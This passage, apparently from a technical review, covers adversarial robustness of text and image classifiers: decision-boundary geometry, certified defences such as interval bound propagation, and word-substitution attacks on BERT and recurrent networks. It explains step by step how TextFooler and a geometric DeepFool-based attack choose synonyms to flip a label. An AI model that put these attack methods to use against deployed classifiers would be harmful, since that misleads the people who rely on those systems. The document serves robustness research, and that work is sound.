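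Σ_w was below λ* for every sentence, as the algebra requires, and usually far below it. The median of log₁₀(λ*/Σ_w) was about 2.05 with soft tokens and 1.47 with paraphrases. These ratios compare squared movements, so in distance the largest movement was typically about 11 times the largest movement towards the boundary when using soft tokens, and about 5 times when using paraphrases. The changes of wording that move FinBERT's representation most therefore move it mostly parallel to its decision boundary.

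The linear model was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the actual movement levelled off while the predicted movement kept growing. The flip condition is exact for tiny changes in a blend of words, but no generated paraphrase was closer to its original than about 0.25, roughly eight times the budget at which the linear model stopped being accurate. The accuracy test also covered only soft tokens, with the original word making up just 42 percent of each blend.

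This mismatch helps explain why the theory predicted many more flips than the search found. At the largest budgets, the linear model classed about 97 percent of sentences as flippable in the paraphrase version. Searching actual paraphrases flipped about 11 percent of sentences with 4 candidates each, 31 percent with 25 candidates and 39 percent with all of them. The linear model overestimates movement, but a few dozen paraphrases also barely sample the direction most likely to cause a flip. Along that direction, the gap between neighbouring candidates was 83 percent of the budget for the typical sentence. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

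The last experiment tested whether Z_w predicts real flips. For each sentence, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found the closest paraphrase that changed FinBERT's label and recorded its proxy distance. Across 184 sentences, the Spearman rank correlation between this distance and Z_w was 0.58. They also used Z_w to predict which sentences had a flip within the median budget and obtained an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen sentence with such a flip had a smaller Z_w than a randomly chosen sentence without one 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

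Z_w therefore ranks sentences by fragility fairly well, but it underestimated the budget needed for every real flip. The paper does not compare Z_w with the plain margin, so the benefit of the extra geometry is unclear, since sentences close to the boundary might flip most easily anyway. The paper also leaves a discrepancy in the counts unexplained. The correlation is supposed to include only sentences that flip, which would make 184 of the 185 flippable, but the search changed the labels of at most 39 percent.

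### What a failed search leaves open

A sentence is vulnerable if even one paraphrase keeps its meaning and changes its label, so a search that finds no such paraphrase rules out only the candidates it tried. If a search fails on all of 100 sentences drawn independently from a source, a formula given by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari supports 95 percent confidence that the same search would succeed on fewer than 3 percent of sentences from that source. A better search might succeed on many more.

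A failed search would be stronger evidence if its candidates covered the permitted changes densely. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if the candidates leave no gap wider than a distance δ, as they define it, the search comes within 2δ√Σ_w of the largest possible movement towards the boundary. This holds only in the linear model, and the required number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 32 directions, halving δ multiplies the number by about 4.3 billion. Searching only along the direction that leads most quickly to the boundary takes far fewer candidates, since five well-placed points guarantee 90 percent of the maximum, but there may be no sentences at those points.

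Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much a failed attack can overstate a classifier's robustness. They trained small convolutional networks on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and allowed up to three changes per sentence. Each change replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in one setting, and a word with a synonym in another. They ran an attack called HotFlip and then checked every permitted variant of every test sentence.

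| Changes allowed | Training | Accuracy under HotFlip (%) | Accuracy against every variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| letters | ordinary | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| letters | on HotFlip attacks | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| words | ordinary | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| words | on HotFlip attacks | 76.8 | 74.6 |

Training on attacked sentences made the letter-based network look robust, but about half of the test sentences had a harmful variant that HotFlip missed. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the label from negative to positive. For synonym swaps, HotFlip missed a harmful variant in only about 2% of sentences. Each sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants, compared with 1.4 million for letter changes. An attack's failure to find a flip is therefore poor evidence of robustness when a sentence has many variants, though it is fairly good evidence when there are few.

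### Proving that no synonym crosses the boundary

Longer texts have too many variants to check individually. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated that the median film review in the IMDB dataset has 10³¹ variants when each word can be replaced with any of its permitted synonyms. A guarantee of robustness therefore has to cover every variant without checking each one. *SAFER* (2020) gives a standard definition, under which a classifier is certified robust on a text if it provably gives the correct label for every version in which at most R words are replaced with synonyms from a fixed table.

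Jia and colleagues found that the simple solution of giving every word the same vector as its synonyms is useless because of chains of similar words. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, these chains would put 19,122 in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The first proofs for neural text classifiers used interval bound propagation, which Jia et al. and Huang et al. both adapted from work on images. Jia et al.'s version takes the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements and records the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every possible choice for that word. The procedure then works through the network, calculating the smallest and largest value each unit could have given the ranges in the previous layer. The result is a range for the signed logit gap between the correct class and its rival. If the whole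 range is above zero, no combination of the permitted synonyms can reach the boundary.

For 1,000 reviews, Jia and colleagues computed the bounds in 5 seconds, while a genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate texts, took over 3 hours. The attack gives an upper limit on the share of reviews that the classifier gets right in every variant, and the bounds give a lower limit. Jia and colleagues report both limits for a convolutional network trained in three ways.

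| Training | Accuracy under attack: upper limit (%) | Proved accuracy: lower limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| with random synonym substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| to improve the interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

For the network trained on random substitutions, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 35.2 percent. For the network trained to improve its bounds, the true share is between 74.2 and 75.0 percent, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81 percent, down from 89 percent with ordinary training.

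Jia and colleagues also checked the original confidence of the predictions that the attack flipped. The network with ordinary training had been more than 70 percent confident in the correct label for 92 percent of these reviews, compared with 14 percent for the robust network trained on the bounds. Synonyms could therefore overturn the ordinary network's confident predictions, but mostly flipped the robust network's less confident ones.

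### Why loose bounds understate robustness

Interval bounds can fail to certify a safe classifier, because the box they put around a word and its synonyms contains combinations of values that no word has. Suppose a word's vector is (0, 0), its only synonym is at (1, 1), and the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The result is zero for both words, so the substitution has no effect. But the box also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the calculated range is −1 to 1. If the network adds up the results for twenty such words, the range becomes −20 to 20 and the proof fails, even though the sum is always zero and no substitution moves the text towards the boundary.

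This kind of looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues report that the bounds were very loose unless they had trained the network to tighten them, and they expect the bounds to be even looser in networks deeper than their own, which had only a few layers. They also tried word vectors adjusted to put synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, which shrinks the region that the bounds have to cover. With these vectors, the share of sentences they could certify rose by up to 33.2 percent.

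Huang and colleagues reduced the excess by replacing the box around the input with a tighter shape, called a simplex. A box that allows any single word to change also allows all of them to change at once, even if the attacker may alter only three. The simplex has one corner for the original sentence and one for each possible substitution, scaled up by the number of changes allowed. When trained on the simplex's bounds, the letter-based network was 73.1 percent accurate both under HotFlip and against every variant. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for ordinary training.

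A proof of robustness covers only the substitutions in its synonym table, and an attacker may choose others. Bouri and Saoud (2025) raise this objection to most certified defences in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. In their comparison of BERT models on IMDB, the model defended with the method from *SAFER* was 9.5 percent accurate under TextFooler, an attack that selects its own synonyms.

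### Bounds on sensitivity and curvature

Bouri and Saoud limit how quickly a network's output can change instead of tracking boxes through it. Their Growth Bound Matrix, M, contains one number for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j. Each entry is at least as large as the steepest rate at which that output can change with that coordinate, over all inputs in a specified region. If a substitution changes coordinate j by δ_j, then

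change in output i ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

If this limit on the logit gap is smaller than the gap itself, the label cannot change.

This bound is also cautious because it assumes that every coordinate pushes the output in the same direction. For the made-up review with a score of 3.0, suppose a synonym is 0.5 away in a 300-dimensional space and the difference is spread evenly, so each coordinate changes by 0.029. If the score can change by at most 0.4 per unit of any coordinate, the bound is 300 × 0.4 × 0.029, or about 3.5. That is more than 3.0, so the bound cannot certify the review. If the coordinates pushed the score up or down at random, the typical change would be about 0.2.

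Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix's entries to the training objective to make the network less sensitive. For a convolutional network on IMDB, this cut the sum from 10,475 to 4,010. Their reported 84.3 percent "certified robust accuracy" is the accuracy under an attack called PSO, which searches for combinations of substitutions. It is therefore an upper limit on robustness, like the attack results of Jia and colleagues, and is not comparable with the 74.2 percent that Jia and colleagues proved. Bouri and Saoud do not report what share of reviews the matrix itself can certify.

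For recurrent networks, the matrix also covers only one step, from a word and the previous internal state to the next state. Proving anything about a word early in a review would require combining the bounds for all later steps, which would give a looser bound.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, the rate at which the network's sensitivity itself changes. Their tensor T contains limits on the second derivatives, and their bound is

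change in output i ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

They describe the resulting guarantees as tighter, but with the same M this bound can't be tighter than the earlier one. M already limits the slope everywhere in the region, so the first sum is enough, and the curvature term only adds to it. Curvature would help if the first sum used the slopes at the original sentence, which can be much smaller than the steepest slopes in the region. Penalising curvature may still make a network more robust, but experiments have to show that.

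The experiments are hard to compare. Bouri and colleagues report up to 90.7 percent "certified" accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, and a gain of 23.4 points over the Growth Bound Matrix. This is again accuracy under PSO, counting only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3 percent. The earlier paper describes a test on randomly sampled texts, without this filter. Multiplying each S-GBT result by the network's accuracy on unaltered texts gives a rough estimate of the share of all texts that the network classifies correctly under attack.

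| Dataset and network | Growth Bound Matrix under PSO (%) | S-GBT under PSO, texts correct beforehand (%) | S-GBT under PSO, all texts, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 84.3 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 67.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, recurrent | 68.6 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

If the earlier results do count all sampled texts, the gain from controlling curvature disappears in all four cases. Both methods also assume that the text keeps its length, so their bounds do not apply when words are deleted.

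## Why boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs: theories and measurements from image classifiers

The idea that adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary comes from research on image classifiers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes, often invisible to people, could make a well-trained network mislabel an image. Random changes of the same size rarely did. An ordinary image therefore seems to lie very close to the boundary in some directions but farther from it in most.

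High-dimensional geometry explains part of this puzzle. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If the nearby boundary is flat, a step in a random direction typically moves the image only about 1/55 of the step's length along the shortest route to the boundary, because the square root of 3,072 is about 55. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary and still keep its label under random noise dozens of times larger than the smallest change that would flip it. Geometry doesn't explain why training puts the boundary so close, and researchers have proposed four main explanations for that.

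### Pockets and straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that wrong labels occupy tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. Test images would almost never fall in a pocket, but nearly every image would have one close by, much as every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin illustrate this idea in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) with a classifier that labels irrational numbers correctly by their sign and gives rational numbers the wrong label. It scores perfectly on numbers drawn at random, since practically all of them are irrational, yet every number has mislabelled numbers close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

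Small pockets also explain poorly why one altered image often fools several networks, even ones with different architectures or training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that separate networks would be unlikely to share errors in such precise locations, and attributes the errors to the networks' nearly linear behaviour instead.

If a classifier's score is w·x, adding a change η to the image x changes the score by w·η. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The most damaging change then moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the score changes by

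εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score changes by about 0.8 for an image of 784 pixels and by 50 for one of 50,000 pixels, although no single pixel changes noticeably in either.

The fast gradient sign method applies this idea to networks by using the gradient of the training error in place of the weights. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of altered MNIST handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong labels. These images were far past the boundary because the method takes a step of fixed size instead of stopping where the label changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the step size for one digit, the wrong label persisted over a wide, continuous range of sizes.

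Some networks, however, have low confidence in their wrong labels. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre, mislabelled 55.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 1.2 percent in those labels.

Tanay and Griffin reply that the original score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the change stays the same. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and found that the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as strong as before. They also made two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Reaching the boundary means turning the right half grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes.

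*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption that networks are linear around an image. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed more of these pieces than a random path did. The path crossed many pieces, so the two images don't lie in the same one, but neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes, and the network could still be roughly linear along the path.

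### A boundary pressed against the data

Tanay and Griffin explain the closeness by how images vary, which is a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary while changing few of their labels, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to the images.

Suppose a flat boundary passes through the midpoint between the average images of two classes, and each average is a distance L from that midpoint. If δ is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two averages, each average lies L cos δ from the boundary. Tilting the boundary therefore shortens this distance, from L at 0 degrees to 0.16L at 81 degrees.

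The cost in accuracy can be tiny. Let v be the variance of the data in the original direction and v_z the variance in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, tilting from angle θ₁ to θ₂ relabels this share of the images:

(1/π) × [arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁)]

With v = 1 and v_z = 0.000001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels it gives to 0.2 percent of the images. If the class averages differ only in the original direction, the same tilt cuts their distance to the boundary by 84 percent.

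Tanay and Griffin observed such tilting in linear classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s. They varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every detail of its training data. As they weakened it, the tilt angle δ rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test errors were lowest at an intermediate setting, so the most tilted boundaries came from overfitting. Deep networks may tilt their boundaries in a similar, curved way, but this remains a hypothesis.

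*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes how a curved boundary could end up close to the data during training. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, like a sheet of paper floating in a box, with clusters of red and blue training examples on it. In this account, training first pulls the boundary flat against the sheet, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes below the red clusters and above the blue ones, instead of forming vertical walls between them. The shortest route to the boundary then leads off the sheet, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise and do not resemble the other class.

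In a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training began, so this early fall, the clinging phase, explains only part of the closeness. In a separate test, attacks restricted to an approximation of the surface on which the images lie needed larger changes than unrestricted attacks and produced recognisable features of the other class. One turned a plane into a "bird" by colouring it and shortening its wings.

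### Fifty directions to the boundary

Finding only the nearest point where the label changes does not show whether that point lies in an isolated pocket or a broad region, so Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary in many directions. They used 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions.

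They compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the training data include adversarial examples with their correct labels. The table shows the accuracy they report after changes of different lengths along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction (%) | Ordinary training, 10th direction (%) | Adversarial training, 1st direction (%) | Adversarial training, 10th direction (%) |
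|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image, alters each of its 3,072 values by slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps. A change of that length flipped the classification of about 98 percent of the images along the first direction and 89 percent along the tenth, relative to the starting accuracy. Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away, but a change of length 2 along the first direction still flipped nearly every image.

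Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions within the space spanned by the directions they had found. As they added more of the found directions to that space, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more and more slowly, with most of the increase coming from the first few. The pattern held for both architectures, and the training method affected the distance more than the architecture did.

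These measurements are incomplete. Fifty directions are a small fraction of 3,072, and on MNIST the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 percent of images. The reported distances also leave out the many random directions along which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values. In the worst case, they cover only about 40 percent of the directions tried for the ordinary network.

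The researchers also measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each. The curvature in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. They used networks with smooth activation functions because the formula uses second derivatives.

At every point examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. With ordinary training, the boundary near images tended, on average, to curve away from them. It curved more strongly between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images, and more strongly along adversarial directions than along random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images.

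Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea of isolated pockets and support the broad regions that Goodfellow and colleagues described. But finding 50 perpendicular directions that reach the boundary requires a curved boundary. A strictly linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat faces between an image's class and its rivals, so the search could find at most nine such directions. A single flat, tilted boundary cannot explain the result either, although a curved version of tilting might.

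The evidence for the dimpled model is mixed. The model predicts that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which agrees with the greater distances. It also predicts sharper turns in the boundary, but Paiton and colleagues measured a flatter one. They did not track the boundary around the surface of natural images, which would have tested the model directly.

### Images with less information

Compressing an image discards information, much as removing words from a sentence does. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) examined how JPEG compression affects the area around 100 correctly classified images. They laid a 61 × 61 grid of points over a plane through each image. One axis followed the direction in which the classifier's error rose fastest, and the other followed a random perpendicular direction.

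They classified every point with and without compression and recorded the logit gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, which they call the margin. As they reduced the JPEG quality from 95 to 10, the average margin shrank and wrong labels took up more of the plane, so losing information brought the boundary closer within these planes.

Evans and colleagues' theoretical argument for this effect is weaker than the measurements. A limit on how fast the logits can change gives a minimum distance to the boundary, not a maximum as they state. A smaller logit gap therefore lowers that minimum but does not prove that the actual distance is smaller.

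They also tested whether compressed images are easier to attack. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when attacked with the fast gradient sign method.

| Attack strength ε | Accuracy without compression (%) | Accuracy with compression before the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1 | 38.2 |
| 0.04 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.08 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

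Compression lowered the accuracy every time, but only by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The difference was larger, at 6.8 to 8.8 points, for six networks trained to resist attacks. Some of the loss of 0.7 to 3.9 points may come from compression alone, which in another test reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1 to 66.3 percent without any attack. Evans and colleagues also report a drop from 23.4 to 8.5 percent for ResNet-18 at a strength of 0.03, but elsewhere they give the first figure as 10.0 percent, so that comparison is unreliable.

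Compressing images after the attack had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 23.4 to 45.9 percent, presumably because it removed some of the attacker's changes. Losing information can therefore move an input towards the boundary or back across it, depending on where the input starts and what is lost.

An input with no useful information can still lie far from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned more than half the probability to one digit for 98.35 percent of them, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent. It often chose 5 and never 8. The noise included values outside the normal pixel range, which can inflate a network's scores, so this is not a pure test of missing information. Still, the preference for certain digits resembles how a text classifier assigns an empty sentence to one class, whatever the original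 sentence said.

### From pixels to words

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument depends on adding up many tiny changes, whereas replacing words makes only a few changes, which are often large. Word replacement is closer to attacks that alter only a few pixels but can change each one by any amount. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) argues that adversarial examples of this kind arise naturally whenever a network divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. The comparison with text is still inexact, because a word has only a few suitable synonyms, while a pixel can take many values.

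In both the tilted and dimpled accounts, the nearest boundary lies in directions where natural data barely vary. An attacker can change pixels freely in those directions, but an altered sentence must still consist of real words. A clumsy synonym might still produce an unusual sentence. A fluent paraphrase is more like changing one natural-looking image into another, and attacks limited to such images needed larger changes.

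Paiton and colleagues also measured distances between images, so their results cannot establish how close sentence representations lie to the boundary. For a two-class classifier with a one-layer head, a search like theirs in the space of sentence representations would find only one direction to the boundary.

The boundary could also be tilted in the sentence space if the representations hardly vary in some directions, but an attacker would still have to find words that move the representation in those directions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found that in FinBERT, the wording changes that moved the representation furthest moved it mostly parallel to the boundary.

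Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, tested whether the number of dimensions matters for text. They trained recurrent networks on IMDB film reviews and Twitter posts, with word embeddings of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,100 numbers per word. They attacked each network with a method based on TextFooler and gave the altered texts to all ten.

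| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered texts (%) | Accuracy of the attacked network (%) | Accuracy of networks with other embedding sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91–95 | 22–33 | 68–86 |
| Twitter | 78.6–82.0 | 56.4–67.0 | 65.0–74.8 |

Larger embeddings did not make the networks easier to fool. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 26 percent with 100 dimensions and 28 percent with 1,100. On Twitter, it rose from 56.4 to 65.4 percent. These results do not refute the linear account for images, because the attack replaced whole words and did not limit the change in each coordinate.

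Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the changes to IMDB reviews in three ways, and only one measure grew with dimension. As the number of dimensions rose from 200 to 1,100, the median straight-line distance between original and altered reviews barely changed, from 15.9 to 15.1. The sum of the changes in all coordinates more than doubled, from 178 to 388, while the largest change in any one coordinate fell from 3.4 to 2.1.

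They attribute the attacks' weak effect on the other networks to the difference in embedding size. They would have needed to retrain a network with the same embedding size and test the altered texts on it to separate size from other differences. The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so some texts may be only slightly past the attacked network's boundary, where a small difference between networks could restore the correct label. They did not measure distances to the boundary, and they ran the attacks only on recurrent networks, not on transformers such as BERT.

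## Where attacked sentences land

Most attacks on text classifiers replace words one at a time, so how far an attacked sentence lands past the decision boundary depends largely on the last replacement. Attack programs differ in how they choose that word.

### How TextFooler chooses its replacements

TextFooler needs no access to a classifier's internal workings, only to its predicted labels and their probabilities. It first ranks the words in a sentence by leave-one-out importance. If deleting a word changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It skips function words such as "the" and "when".

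TextFooler then works down the ranking. For each word, it looks up the 50 closest words in an embedding space designed to group synonyms, drops any with a cosine similarity below 0.7, and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence and uses a separate sentence encoder to reject those that change the meaning too much. If no candidate changes the label, it picks the one that most reduces confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word. If any candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops.

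Each replacement before the last therefore moves the sentence as far towards a change of label as the available synonyms allow. For the last one, the program checks only that the label has changed, not the size of the classifier's score, so the most similar candidate may be just past the boundary or well beyond it.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on fine-tuned BERT models. MR is a collection of short film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews.

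| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

That is about 3 words in an MR review and 13 in an IMDB review. The ranking matters a lot. When the program replaced the same share of words in random order, accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3 percent.

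Other attacks approach the boundary from the misclassified side. *HQA-Attack* (2024) is designed for attackers who see only the predicted label, not its probability. It starts with a text that the classifier already mislabels, restores some of the original words, and then makes further changes to bring the meaning closer to the original. The paper interprets these steps as moving the text back towards the boundary, but does not measure this movement. A word's effect depends on the words around it, so restoring one could instead push the text deeper into the wrong class.

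### An attack that follows the shortest route

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used the position of the decision boundary to choose synonyms. Their attack needs full access to the classifier. It first replaces each word in turn with an unknown word, whose embedding is all zeros, to find the word whose replacement most lowers the original label's probability. It then collects synonyms for that word from WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

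To choose among the synonyms, the attack computes the sentence representation v of the current text and uses DeepFool to find the nearest point b on the boundary. The direction from v to b, scaled to length one, is u. If replacing the word with a given synonym would move the representation to v′, its progress is

progress = (v′ − v)·u

The attack picks the synonym that moves the sentence furthest toward the boundary, or leaves the word alone if every synonym moves the sentence away from it. It repeats this with another word until the label changes or it runs out of words.

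For the made-up review at (0.6, 0.3), u is (−0.6, −0.8). A synonym that moves the review by (−0.5, −0.45), to (0.1, −0.15), makes 0.66 of progress along u, which is enough to cross the boundary 0.6 away. A synonym that moves the review by (0.8, −0.6) makes no progress along u, although the move is longer.

Meng and Wattenhofer attacked convolutional and recurrent networks with a single-layer head. With two classes, the boundary is flat and DeepFool's answer is exact, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. The direction u stays the same throughout the attack, so the synonym that makes the most progress is the one that leaves the lowest confidence in the original label. The geometry therefore leads to the same choice as TextFooler's rule for every replacement except the last.

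Suppose either of two synonyms would flip the review's label, one landing 0.06 beyond the boundary and the other 0.6 beyond it. TextFooler picks whichever keeps the sentence more similar to the original. The geometric attack always picks the second, because it finds the direction in which the boundary is closest and then moves the sentence as far as it can in that direction. The classifier is then 95.3 percent confident in the wrong label, compared with 57.4 percent for the first synonym.

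Meng and Wattenhofer compared their attack with PWWS, an earlier method that uses word importance and the original label's probability. The table shows the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label each attack changed and the share of words it replaced.

| Dataset and network | Geometric attack: flipped (%) | Geometric attack: words replaced (%) | PWWS: flipped (%) | PWWS: words replaced (%) |
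|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 96.1 | 3.2 | 89.0 | 3.6 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 99.1 | 3.0 | 84.1 | 3.8 |
| AG News, convolutional | 86.5 | 16.3 | 86.0 | 10.0 |
| AG News, recurrent | 87.1 | 14.9 | 79.9 | 15.3 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the attack was built for networks that give each word the same embedding in every context. They are also weak evidence that choosing synonyms geometrically helps. IMDB has two classes, so the geometric method picks the same synonyms as choosing by confidence, and the advantage there probably comes from other differences between the attacks.

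The paper's six worked examples, all from the recurrent networks, are more useful here because they include the distance from the boundary after every replacement. A positive distance means the sentence is on the side of the original label.

| Text | Words replaced | Distance at the start | Distance before the last replacement | Distance at the end | Final confidence in the original label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
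| review of a dinosaur film | 3 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 42.9 |
| review of a festival short | 2 | 1.56 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 15.9 |
| review of a tedious film | 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | −0.19 (printed as −1.89) | 40.2 |
| news about alternative energy | 2 | 2.65 | 0.34 | −2.19 | 0.5 |
| news about a convicted spammer | 1 | 2.64 | 2.64 | −0.98 | 8.7 |
| news about an execution in Japan | 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 | −1.60 | 1.6 |

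The printed distance of −1.89 is probably a misprint. In the other film review rows, the confidence matches the sigmoid formula with a weight difference of length 2.1. By that formula, a distance of −1.89 would give about 2 percent confidence in the original label, but the reported confidence is 40.2 percent, which corresponds to a distance of −0.19.

With that correction, the final distances range from 8 to 101 percent of the starting distances. Replacing "killer" with "slayer" moved the news item about the execution from 1.59 on one side of the boundary to 1.60 on the other. In the review of the festival short, changing "great" to "smashing" moved the text almost exactly to the boundary, with 50.1 percent confidence in the original label. The next replacement moved it 0.79 past the boundary. One synonym can therefore move a text by more than its original distance to the boundary, though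 six examples chosen as illustrations cannot show what is typical.

### Confidence in the wrong label

Attack studies usually report how many labels flipped and how many words changed, so direct measurements of where the texts ended up seem scarce. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports the average confidence in the wrong label after successful attacks. For the main tests, the team sampled 1,000 test examples per dataset and attacked those that the classifier had labelled correctly.

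They used four attacks. TextFooler takes replacement words from a list of synonyms, and BAE takes them from a language model that predicts masked words. SemAttack uses the classifier's gradients to search for changes in the space of word embeddings. The fourth attack, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), uses gradients to optimise a probability distribution over replacement tokens and then draws altered texts from it. The table shows the results for BERT.

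| Dataset | Classes | TextFooler (%) | BAE (%) | SemAttack (%) | Gradient-based attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 78.4 | 86.9 | 80.1 | 98.8 |
| Yelp | 2 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 99.2 |
| AG News | 4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 95.4 |
| SNLI | 3 | 68.3 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 60.0 |

On Yelp, TextFooler and the gradient-based attack both succeeded on more than 99 percent of the texts they attacked, but the classifier's confidence was 64.9 percent after TextFooler and 99.2 percent after the gradient-based attack. For a single text with two classes, these figures correspond to logit gaps of 0.6 and 4.9. The claim that attacked sentences land just past the boundary therefore fits TextFooler on Yelp fairly well and the gradient-based attack badly. On SNLI, however, the gradient-based attack produced the lowest confidence.

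The classifier labelled one news item altered by the gradient-based attack "business" with 100 percent confidence. The confidence is probably this high because the attack optimises its replacements together instead of adding them until the label flips. The altered item reported on "accession talks with Barcelona", so the attack had changed the facts as well as the label.

Some of the confidence in "wrong" labels may be justified, because replacing a word can change a sentence's sentiment. BAE, which is not limited to synonyms, turned the SST-2 review "at once half-baked and overheated" into "at once warm and overheated", which is less clearly negative.

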